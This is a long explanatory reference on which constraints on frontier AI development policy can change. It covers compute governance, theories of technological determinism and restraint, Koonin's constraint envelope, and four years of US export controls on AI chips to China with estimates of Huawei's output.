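# Which Constraints on Frontier AI Development Policy Can Realistically Change

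## The constraints, the levers and how to compare them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI as the five labs with the most computing power in late 2025. Governments have tried to influence what such companies build, how fast and with what precautions, through means such as export licences, reporting duties and subsidies. Every attempt faces conditions that the government did not choose: chips are scarce, a few firms dominate the industry, the labs race one another, and officials see little of what happens inside them. One view is that technology, rivalry between states and slow institutions leave policymakers almost no room to act. Another is that some of these conditions will change under pressure,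 though people who hold this view disagree about which ones, how far and for how long.

### Compute and where it comes from

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. In training, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Running the finished model for users (inference) takes far fewer chips per copy, but more compute in total because so many copies run at once.

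*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. The amount of compute a dollar could buy took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. They had reason to, because researchers have found "scaling laws" under which each tenfold increase in training compute cuts a model's prediction error by roughly the same proportion.

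Two units of compute appear in policy debates, and they measure different things. The size of a training run is a total, in arithmetic operations. The size of a stock of chips is a rate, in operations per second, and the usual way to add up chips of different strength is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia chip that was the most common in AI work in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the definition:

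H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. Google's TPUv7 peaks at about 2.3 times that, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real runs take longer. Peak speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference, so H100-equivalents are good for comparing stocks of chips but a rougher guide to what the chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when the count based on 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

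The supply chain for frontier models starts with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides the rest of the chain into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips, and nearly all of them use TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, to manufacture them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package. Huawei's chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

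Other firms mount the packaged chips in servers and install them in data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Most of the chips belong to hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute.

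### Two senses of "constraint"

The word "constraint" covers two kinds of limit in this field. One kind limits developers, who want more chips than they can buy because of shortages at particular steps in the supply chain. Based on Epoch AI figures, the four largest chip designers outside China used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge processor output. A processor plant could in principle switch from phone chips to AI chips, but there was hardly any spare memory or packaging capacity to redirect.

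Chips also need electricity, about 1,000 watts each at full load. By late 2025, AI data centres together could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips take time to install, too. Sellers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, of which OpenAI used perhaps 1.7 million.

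Money is the remaining limit on developers, and the evidence on how much it constrains them is mixed. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and a June analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the five big hyperscalers were on course to spend more on construction and equipment than their operations brought in. But Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be what first stops frontier compute from growing.

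The other kind of constraint limits governments. Officials may not know who is training which models, and they may fear that a domestic rule would give a foreign rival the lead. They also write laws more slowly than the technology changes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives an example from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the threshold, so officials had to update it six times within a decade. Even so, the rule became less and less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries.

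A limit on developers can give governments leverage. Few companies can make AI chips, so a government with authority over one of them can restrict supply through licensing, which would not work if anyone could make the chips. A programme that relieved the chip shortage by bringing in many new makers would leave later governments with less leverage.

### Parameters and levers

*Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 survey of the field for the Institute for Law & AI, separates the problem from the tools. It uses "strategic parameters" for the features of the world that largely determine what sort of problem AI governance is. Technical parameters cover how fast the technology advances, by what route, and with what dangers. Deployment parameters cover who can build advanced systems, and so include the spread of chips, talent and data across countries. Governance parameters are the conditions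 for making rules, such as public trust, existing law and the state's capacity to enforce its rules.

Maas defines a "lever" as a tool that an actor can use to shape how advanced AI turns out, to influence what other important actors decide, or to alter the strategic parameters themselves. The last use matters most here because it means that policy can change some of the conditions that constrain it. For example, the spread of chips across countries is a parameter, and an export licence is a lever that acts on it. State capacity is also a parameter, and a legislature can change it by paying for two hundred technically trained inspectors. Some parameters are structural conditions, which change slowly and which no single actor can change at will, but this is a matter of degree that only evidence can settle in each case.

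History has examples of both outcomes. Maas counts the control of nuclear weapons as an imperfect but remarkably robust success. Of the 69 states that have at some time looked able to pursue the bomb, ten built it and seven started programmes but abandoned them. By contrast, the US treated encryption as a weapon and restricted its export even to allies, but open-source software and European anger at US spying helped loosen the rules considerably by the late 1990s. One of many differences between the cases is that a bomb needs scarce material, while an algorithm can be shared as text.

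### The claim that compute is governable

That contrast between material and text is central to the best-known argument for policy in this area. The three technical inputs to AI are compute, data and algorithms, and all three depend on human talent. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because it has four properties that the other inputs mostly lack.

It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling, and the building around it needs permits and a grid connection. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by pulling the plug; a published algorithm allows nothing of the kind. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and read their specifications, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. And few firms make it. ASML and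 TSMC have no close substitutes at the most advanced level, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when the paper appeared. The paper scores each input, and also the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
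| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

From these properties, the paper concludes that a government could see who is developing advanced AI, steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them. The scores are the judgement of nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time. In their summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion of industry bias "healthy". The argument is best treated as a starting claim to test against what governments have since managed to do.

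Epoch AI, a private group, has already partly tested detectability. It looks for data centres in satellite images, identifying them by their rows of cooling fans, backup generators and a substation, and then checks air-quality permits and company statements. Epoch AI reported that its database held 13 American sites at launch, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026 coverage had reached an estimated 46% (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%), which is a lot for a group that cannot compel disclosure. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the group concentrates on large and recent sites. But many data centres under 100 megawatts go unnoticed, and even when a building is well documented, outsiders may not be able to tell which lab rents the chips inside or what it runs on them. Sastry and colleagues had warned that finding a data centre is not enough to know what models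 it holds.

A more serious objection is that better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, by about a factor of three each year according to *Beyond Training* (2026). At that rate, an ability that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 370 of the same chips in three years, and 370 chips are much easier to hide. According to the same paper, developers can also use less compute to train a model and more to run it, since a smaller model can match a larger one if it reasons at length or makes many attempts at each problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the separate problem that policies relying on hardware controls tend to assume, without demonstrating it, that the necessary technology works.

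Heim and colleagues replied to the point about algorithms that efficiency reduces the compute needed for any fixed level of ability, but as long as more compute still produces better models, the best ones will come from the few developers with the most chips. The disagreement therefore depends on where the danger lies. Compute remains a good lever if the danger lies in the newest and strongest models, but if it lies in a fixed ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the lever works only for the few years when that ability takes a lot of compute. They also concede that some specialised systems never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4.

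### Four questions for every lever

Comparing a chip licence with a fine or an inspection power takes a common scale. The following four questions are this reference's own yardstick.

1. Who can use the lever? A minister who already has the legal power can act within weeks. A power that needs a new statute, or another state's consent, may never exist.
2. How large is its effect, compared with what would have happened anyway?
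3. How quickly do the people and firms affected adapt?
4. Does the effect survive a change of government?

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose only two firms in the world make a pump that cools AI servers, and one of them is in a country called Norland. Norland's trade minister forbids the firm from supplying any data centre that refuses an outside safety inspector. She can already do this without anyone's permission, so the lever does well on the first question.

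In the following months the world adds 10% less compute than it otherwise would have. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate a 10% shortfall amounts to a delay of only about six weeks. Cutting additions in half would amount to a delay of about nine months. The other pump maker then opens a second factory abroad and several server builders switch to a different cooling system, which reduces the shortfall to 2% by the end of the year, or a delay of roughly a week.

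Two years later Norland holds an election, and the new minister cancels the order with a signature. If parliament had written the inspections into law, he would have needed a vote. Some data centres keep their inspectors because their insurers now expect them, so a little of the effect remains after the order ends. The second factory also stays open, so the next Norland government that tries to use the pump as leverage will control much less of the market.

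These questions apply to constraints on both developers and governments. The constraints on developers include the distribution of advanced chips between countries, the total supply of compute, the concentration of the markets for chips, cloud services and models, and the commercial pressure on labs to move fast. The constraints on governments include how little regulators can see inside developers, the rivalry that makes states reluctant to bind themselves, and the time it takes to make a rule and keep it in force. Assessing any lever that works through chips also requires first establishing how much a shortage of compute limits what a developer can build.

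## Why some conditions are thought to be beyond policy

Four theories imply that governments could use their policy tools skilfully and still change little that matters. Three are about technology in general and concern, respectively, competition between states, the way large systems become harder to change as they age, and the timing of regulation. The fourth, which the physicist Steven Koonin published in June 2026, is about frontier AI itself. All four relate to technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and societies have to adapt to it. Scholars mostly use the phrase to criticise one another, but these theories give reasons that can be tested against evidence.

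### Competition between states

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of determinism that he called military–economic adaptationism. The argument has four steps:

1. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in the institutions they build around them.
2. Some of these combinations produce more wealth and military power than others.
3. Societies compete, and the weaker ones lose ground to the stronger or copy them to avoid that fate.
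4. The combinations that confer power therefore spread, even where people would have preferred something else.

A society can refuse a useful technology for a while, but refusing puts it at a greater disadvantage as its rivals get stronger. In Dafoe's broader theory, this competition is one of several pressures that can select among technologies. That leaves room for constructivism, the view that the values and interests of social groups shape what engineers build.

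He reconciles the two views by arguing that both can be right at different scales. A historian who follows one invention for ten years will find arguments, accidents and options that were never pursued, while one who compares whole societies over centuries will find that most ended up with similar tools.

In Britain, for example, Parliament passed laws from 1882 that kept electricity suppliers small and inside the boundaries of local authorities, some of them medieval in origin. Early in the twentieth century greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, as the historian Thomas Hughes recounts in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991). Chicago had a single system with a few large stations and lower costs. Hughes found nothing wrong with British science or engineering, and concluded that politics had shaped the technology.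 But the First World War exposed the weakness of the patchwork, and in 1926 Parliament set up a board to build a national grid, so over fifty years Britain followed its competitors towards larger systems.

For policy, the timing matters as much as the outcome. The British arrangement was visibly inefficient, yet it lasted more than forty years. A law on frontier AI that lasted ten years would outlast most current plans. Competition can also work much faster. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

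How quickly competition between states changes policy seems to depend on how plainly a technology changes the balance of power and how threatened governments feel. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that this competition makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up the use of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. They also note that large differences in how intensively countries use technology explain much of the gap between rich and poor countries. Most of the countries that lag behind still exist, so competition must be slow to eliminate them. Fear changes policy faster, because a minister can act on it before any rival has gained an advantage.

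According to *Engines of Power*, the major theories of military innovation deal with narrow developments such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, although general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer arguably have deeper military effects. AI as a whole is a general-purpose technology like electricity, but a model that could break into a rival's military networks would be closer to a nuclear weapon.

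For decisions made this decade, the pressure on governments comes mostly from the losses they expect competition to cause. Expected losses can stop a policy as effectively as real ones. But governments can be wrong about how close a rival is or how much harm a six-month delay would do, and better information can change their expectations.

### Momentum and entrenchment

Hughes argued that people have real choices while a technological system is young, as when direct and alternating current competed to carry electricity. Once the system has spread, it acquires "technological momentum" and becomes hard to steer. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of his book *Networks of Power*, attributes this momentum to engineers who have learned one way of working, factories that make parts for one kind of machine, and investors who have money in the equipment.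 Government agencies, professional societies and engineering schools then grow up around the system and come to depend on it. In his essay *Technological Momentum*, Hughes compared such systems to the bureaucracies that Max Weber likened to an iron cage, and judged them even more rigid because they also include physical plant. But he added that momentum "is not irresistible".

Competition favours whatever makes a society powerful, but momentum can work against it by preserving whatever is already in place, such as the QWERTY keyboard, which has outlasted the rival Dvorak layout. Momentum can also preserve rules, as when Norland's insurers came to expect inspectors.

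AI has a great deal of money and skill behind it, but most of its hardware is new. If additions of compute keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the period since 2024, about 60% of the compute in existence will always be less than a year old, and 84% less than two years old. A rule that applied only to new chips would therefore cover most of the world's stock within two years. A similar rule for power stations would take decades to do so, because they run for decades. This advantage shrinks if growth slows, and it does not extend to the buildings, grid connections and companies, which last much longer than chips.

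Momentum need not be the last stage of a system's life. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend Hughes's sequence with later phases in which a mature system changes shape, meets opposition or shrinks.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem of timing. While a technology is new and easy to redirect, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify interfering. By the time the harms are clear, people and firms depend on it, and control has become, in his words, "costly and slow". The dilemma disappears if someone can foresee the harm early or if the technology stays easy to change later.

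Collingridge thought governments could do something about both. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, which includes a list of remedies. He advised keeping several technical options open so that no single one becomes indispensable, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and managing entrenchment. He also preferred systems of many small units to systems of a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

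Frontier AI does badly by that last standard because it relies on gigawatt data centres, and very large sites are harder to give up. But Sastry and colleagues count the same concentration as an advantage for governments, since large sites are easier to find.

Regulators have done better since 1980 than Collingridge expected. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares the dilemma with several decades of practice, rejects its most extreme form, in which adequate control is impossible. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as by releasing a known pollutant. They also did well with airliners and nuclear reactors, even though the risks were hard to calculate. A few competent organisations ran the reactors, engineers could build in redundant safeguards, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. A moratorium on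 early gene-splicing experiments was feasible while experts assessed the danger, because the scientists formed a small community and public funders had a say in their work.

The article also describes where regulators struggled. They were slow when the harm came from a previously unknown mechanism, such as the destruction of ozone by chlorofluorocarbons, which researchers discovered in the 1970s. They also had trouble with harms that depend on how people choose to use a product, and with loosely defined technologies, among which the article includes AI. The name of such a technology covers so many different activities that a rule based on it tends to restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

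Frontier training is a mixed case. A few technically able organisations run it, as with reactors, but these companies do not depend on research grants, and there is no general agreement that their work needs strict control. A rule for large training runs is at least easier to define than one for "AI".

Some scholars expect AI to become easier to control as it matures. *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* draws on the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography to predict that researchers will lose influence over AI while the state becomes more willing and able to control it, through tools such as export controls. The United States has since imposed export controls on AI chips, which fits this prediction. But the state can also lose control, as it did with encryption, where it had to relax its export rules.

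### Technologies that countries held back

A more direct test of determinism is to look for useful technologies that societies chose not to pursue. AI Impacts, a research group, and Matthijs Maas have each collected cases of restraint, and the most discussed modern examples include supersonic airliners, nuclear power and human cloning. The obvious objection is that these technologies were worth less than they seemed, so societies lost little by giving them up.

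The objection works fairly well for supersonic airliners. They failed commercially, and no country lost power or much wealth by flying more slowly. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and in 1973 the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The ban stood until President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025. The Anglo-French Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service, and they burned a great deal of fuel per passenger. The ban cannot explain all of the commercial failure, since Concorde's best routes, from London and Paris to New York, ran over the ocean and stayed open.

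Nuclear power is a harder case for determinists because it was valuable. It supplies about two-thirds of French electricity but only a fifth of American electricity, and American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from coal plants killed 13,200 Americans in 2010. Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history, is projected to kill about 4,000 people over the long term. The United States therefore gave up real benefits because of some mixture of public fear, regulation and high construction costs. It did not fall behind its rivals as a result, because coal and gas could produce the same electricity.

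Laws against cloning and stem-cell work were less effective where demand for the work was stronger. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no one has shown that a cloned human has been born. Few people wanted cloned children, and many countries banned human cloning. But researchers easily got around badly written laws against cloning and stem-cell work where the science was valuable to them.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for a theory based on military competition to explain. Few inventions have added more to a state's power, yet most of the states that at some time looked able to pursue a bomb never built one. Nuclear-armed allies protected many of them, and the United States pressured several others to hold back. Military competition can therefore lead to restraint, as well as weaken it, when one state is strong enough.

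The record is therefore evidence against the claim that useful technologies always overcome restraint. It also suggests that restraint lasts where demand is weak, a substitute exists, or a powerful state supports it. Demand for frontier AI is very strong, but last year's model is a ready substitute. If the newest systems were limited, users would lose only the improvement over the systems they already have. That improvement may be small for a hospital and large for a military planner, which is one reason the strategic objection to limits is stronger than the commercial one.

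In *No True Scotland*, Maas defends the use of much older evidence, from premodern societies that took surprising technological paths, against critics who dismiss those societies as not properly technological. He argues that the usual tests of a "real" technological civilisation are circular or arbitrary. Building in wood does not disqualify a society, and a list of necessary inventions cannot show that every civilisation was bound to make them. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas discusses, held that market economies are different because competition for profit guides technical change in them and makes its path more predictable. Maas is persuasive that the set of possible technologies is wider than it looks, but the reactors are better evidence than the ancient cases for a government that has to act within ten years under modern markets and rivalries.

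### Koonin's constraint envelope

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, distinguishes regulating the use of AI from regulating its development. Governments already regulate how companies use AI in areas such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, and Koonin thinks this can work. He has doubts about regulating the development of ever more capable systems, where he sees three structural problems.

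One such condition is the difficulty of verification. Inspectors can check nuclear programmes because bombs need enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. He argues that AI leaves nothing comparable, because data centres serve many purposes, anyone can copy a model's files in seconds, and the basic methods are public.

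The self-interest problem is that states keep agreements while compliance requires little sacrifice and break them when it requires a lot. Koonin's main example is the series of climate treaties whose results have fallen far short of their aims. He expects AI to be worse because a state that holds back gives up military as well as economic advantages. Open societies would also comply visibly, while nobody could check whether closed ones did, so a treaty would bind the open societies, which worry him least.

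AI's beneficial applications create a domestic obstacle to limiting it. Limits would deprive ordinary people of better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields, whereas giving up nuclear weapons took away nothing they could see. The doctors, farmers and software developers who benefit from AI would eventually defeat any government that tried to impose such limits. Koonin acknowledges popular resistance to AI in the United States but says it is directed at how companies use the technology, not at American leadership in developing it.

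Together these problems form what Koonin calls the constraint envelope, the limits within which a policy must stay to work at all. He makes six recommendations that he thinks fit inside it. Governments should say openly that they cannot stop capable AI from appearing. They should require labs to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show them in confidence to a designated public body. They should spend on defence, for example on hardening infrastructure and protecting model files from theft, and they should treat American leadership at the frontier as a goal in itself. Abroad, they should seek narrow agreements on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Finally, they should fund interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has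 learned and how it will behave. Koonin does not regard the envelope as fixed, because success in this research would make verification easier.

Koonin's case on verification is strongest for smaller models. He imagines a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a rented cluster, which outsiders could not distinguish from a weather forecast. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by a standard rule of thumb. A thousand H100s could do this in about ten weeks at their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind in training, and a project that size is easy to hide. But OpenAI was using well over a thousand times as much compute in late 2025, in buildings that satellites can see, though they cannot see inside. Koonin also describes frontier development in two incompatible ways, as the work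 of a small number of private companies and as a global activity of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions. The second description fits AI research in general, but the first fits the frontier, and a small number of companies is much easier to regulate.

The climate treaties are a selective comparison on the question of self-interest. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That agreement fits Koonin's rule, since manufacturers had developed substitutes and compliance became affordable. It also shows that engineers and negotiators can help change the cost of compliance. Nothing comparable is yet available for AI.

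The beneficial-applications argument is weaker than it appears. Nuclear power also had broad benefits, but the people who benefited did not rush to defend it. An oncologist will certainly object if a government takes away a diagnostic tool she uses, but she may hardly notice a delay to a model that does not exist yet. The labs and their investors, who are few and well organised, are the most certain to resist such a delay.

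The verification and self-interest problems mostly disappear for a country that wants only to govern its own labs, because a government can send inspectors to a company on its own territory without a treaty. Koonin's own proposal for confidential records depends on this. The political problem remains, and his warning that a lab could escape supervision by moving abroad, spreading out its operations or publishing its models still applies. He gives no example of a lab that has done so, and each route is expensive. A lab that moved would need chips and perhaps gigawatts of power in its new home, and one that published its best models would be giving away what it sells.

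Koonin's objection to slowing American labs also differs in kind from his objection to treaties. He calls regulation that slows Western developers alone "strategic abdication", which makes sense only if such regulation would slow them. A government that cared more about safety than about its lead could accept everything he says about global control and still slow its own labs.

### What each theory predicts

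The predictions drawn here from Dafoe, Hughes and Collingridge are inferences, because these works are not about frontier AI. "Access" means how much regulators can see inside the labs.

| | Compute | Concentration | Incentives | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Dafoe) | Denying chips to a rival works for some years, until it builds its own supply | Governments protect large firms that add to national power | Rules that slow labs weaken as rivals catch up | Disclosure lasts, since it costs little power |
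| Momentum (Hughes) | New chips are easier to steer than existing sites and suppliers | Leading firms keep their position after their technical edge has shrunk | Labs keep racing even if rivalry between states eases | Inspection is hard to start and hard to abolish |
| Dilemma of control (Collingridge) | Limits come before the evidence or after the build-out | Authorities act once the market has settled | Strict duties follow visible harm, at high cost | Early access is worth most, because it reveals harms sooner |
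| Koonin | Controls leak through other countries and home-grown production | National rules cover domestic firms but not the rest of the world | Broad restraint collapses under political and strategic pressure | Domestic transparency works, without slowing anyone abroad |

Some findings would distinguish between these theories. A chip restriction that is highly effective at first and weakens as the target builds its own industry would fit Dafoe's account, while one that is evaded from the first month would support Koonin's. If governments find frontier AI easier to regulate as it spreads, Collingridge's dilemma does not describe it well. And if American labs kept up their pace after every foreign rival had fallen far behind, momentum or commercial competition at home would explain that pace better than fear of another state.

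## Deciding who gets advanced chips

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to stop China from getting the most capable AI chips and the means of making them. This effort has produced more evidence than any other attempt to influence AI development by controlling access to compute. Officials have tightened some rules, loosened others and dropped one before anyone had to comply with it, and researchers have estimated how many chips China makes, smuggles and rents.

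### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a branch of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of items that companies may not send to certain destinations without a licence. A company that wants to ship AI servers abroad has to work through four questions:

1. Do the chips exceed the technical thresholds on the list?
2. Is the buyer in a restricted country, or does it have its headquarters or ultimate parent company in one?
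3. Does the seller know that the buyer has a prohibited use in mind? "Knowledge" here includes being aware that such a use is highly probable.
4. If the sale needs a licence, will BIS grant one? Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost every application, while under "case-by-case review" it may agree.

BIS can change the answer to any of these by publishing a new rule, often with immediate effect and without a vote in Congress.

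Most of the factories that matter are outside the United States. American officials regulate their output through "foreign direct product" rules, which cover foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines, have adopted their own restrictions. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists exemptions from American rules among the rewards for doing so.

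The controls cover chipmaking machines, memory and finished chips, and each type of control takes effect at a different speed. Losing access to finished chips hurts a developer within months, while a cutoff in memory takes longer to hurt because chip designers can stockpile it before the rule takes effect. Restrictions on machines hardly change this year's supply, but they largely decide whether China can build a replacement industry. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet ones and has to expose the finest layers several times, which lowers output and raises costs.

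Washington targeted the whole Chinese AI industry, not only the army's suppliers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the armed forces can always use the best commercial AI, so a rule covering only military buyers would not have cut off that access.

### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the H800, which processed data about as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that US officials put too much weight on connection speed, which manufacturers could easily adjust, and underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone whose processor SMIC had made with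 a 7-nanometre process. US officials had hoped to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean denser circuits).

In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, which is processing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through third parties. It reports that the rules covered more kinds of manufacturing equipment too. Firms headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever they took delivery. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stayed outside the controls until BIS added a category for it in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. That gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile it.

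The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most favoured group, and limited the computing power many of the others could receive. It also controlled the model weights, or trained parameters, of some advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Before that deadline, the Trump administration's head of BIS told his enforcement officers to ignore the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

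Export policy reversed again within months. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rules, and by April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That month the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of sales in one quarter. The US government relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of new AI compute, at least by rated speed, largely because of the interruption in H20 supply.

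Another measure, the "Affiliates Rule" of September 2025, applied export restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In November, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reported that BIS had suspended the rule after trade negotiations with China.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the rules for a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register text (2026), shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and buyers had to screen remote users.

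Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, but halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. It moved the capacity to newer chips for American customers, then announced in mid-March that it would resume H200 production. As with the H20, Washington's permission was not enough for a sale.

These reversals show that a rule an agency made alone is easy to undo, but the core of the policy has lasted. Four years after the first rules, and under a different president, China still cannot legally buy Nvidia's newest chips or the best lithography machines. Most of the changes have affected older or weaker chips and third countries. Although the Diffusion Rule was not being enforced, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that Chinese-headquartered firms still needed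 licences for advanced chips abroad.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a reasonable guide to what the controls on machines and memory have achieved. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production from how much memory the company could get from each source and how many Ascend chips that memory would support. It estimated 750,000 chips with slower memory that is easier to obtain, 430,000 with HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. The total of 1.5 million matches a figure the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

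The researchers then converted each type of chip into H100-equivalents:

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average six to seven times as powerful, so the total computing power of Nvidia's output is about 26 times that of Huawei's. Even with the values most favorable to Huawei in Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei produces 6% as much computing power as Nvidia. The comparison uses rated speeds, which probably overstates Huawei's relative output, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips in use more of the time. Huawei is most competitive in linking chips together. Its largest system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack.

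Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output today. An AI processor spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters, and it sits idle without fast memory beside it. Chinese companies have only begun to produce this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and their supply is enough for 16% of this year's Ascend chips. The 750,000 chips with slower memory are a compromise, better suited to processing a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic, than to generating an answer, which needs constant access to memory.

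About a third of this year's chips depend on foreign HBM, most of it from the stockpile or from past smuggling. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The December 2024 memory control has therefore taken about two years to reach its full effect, and anyone assessing it in 2025 would have found it much weaker than it now looks.

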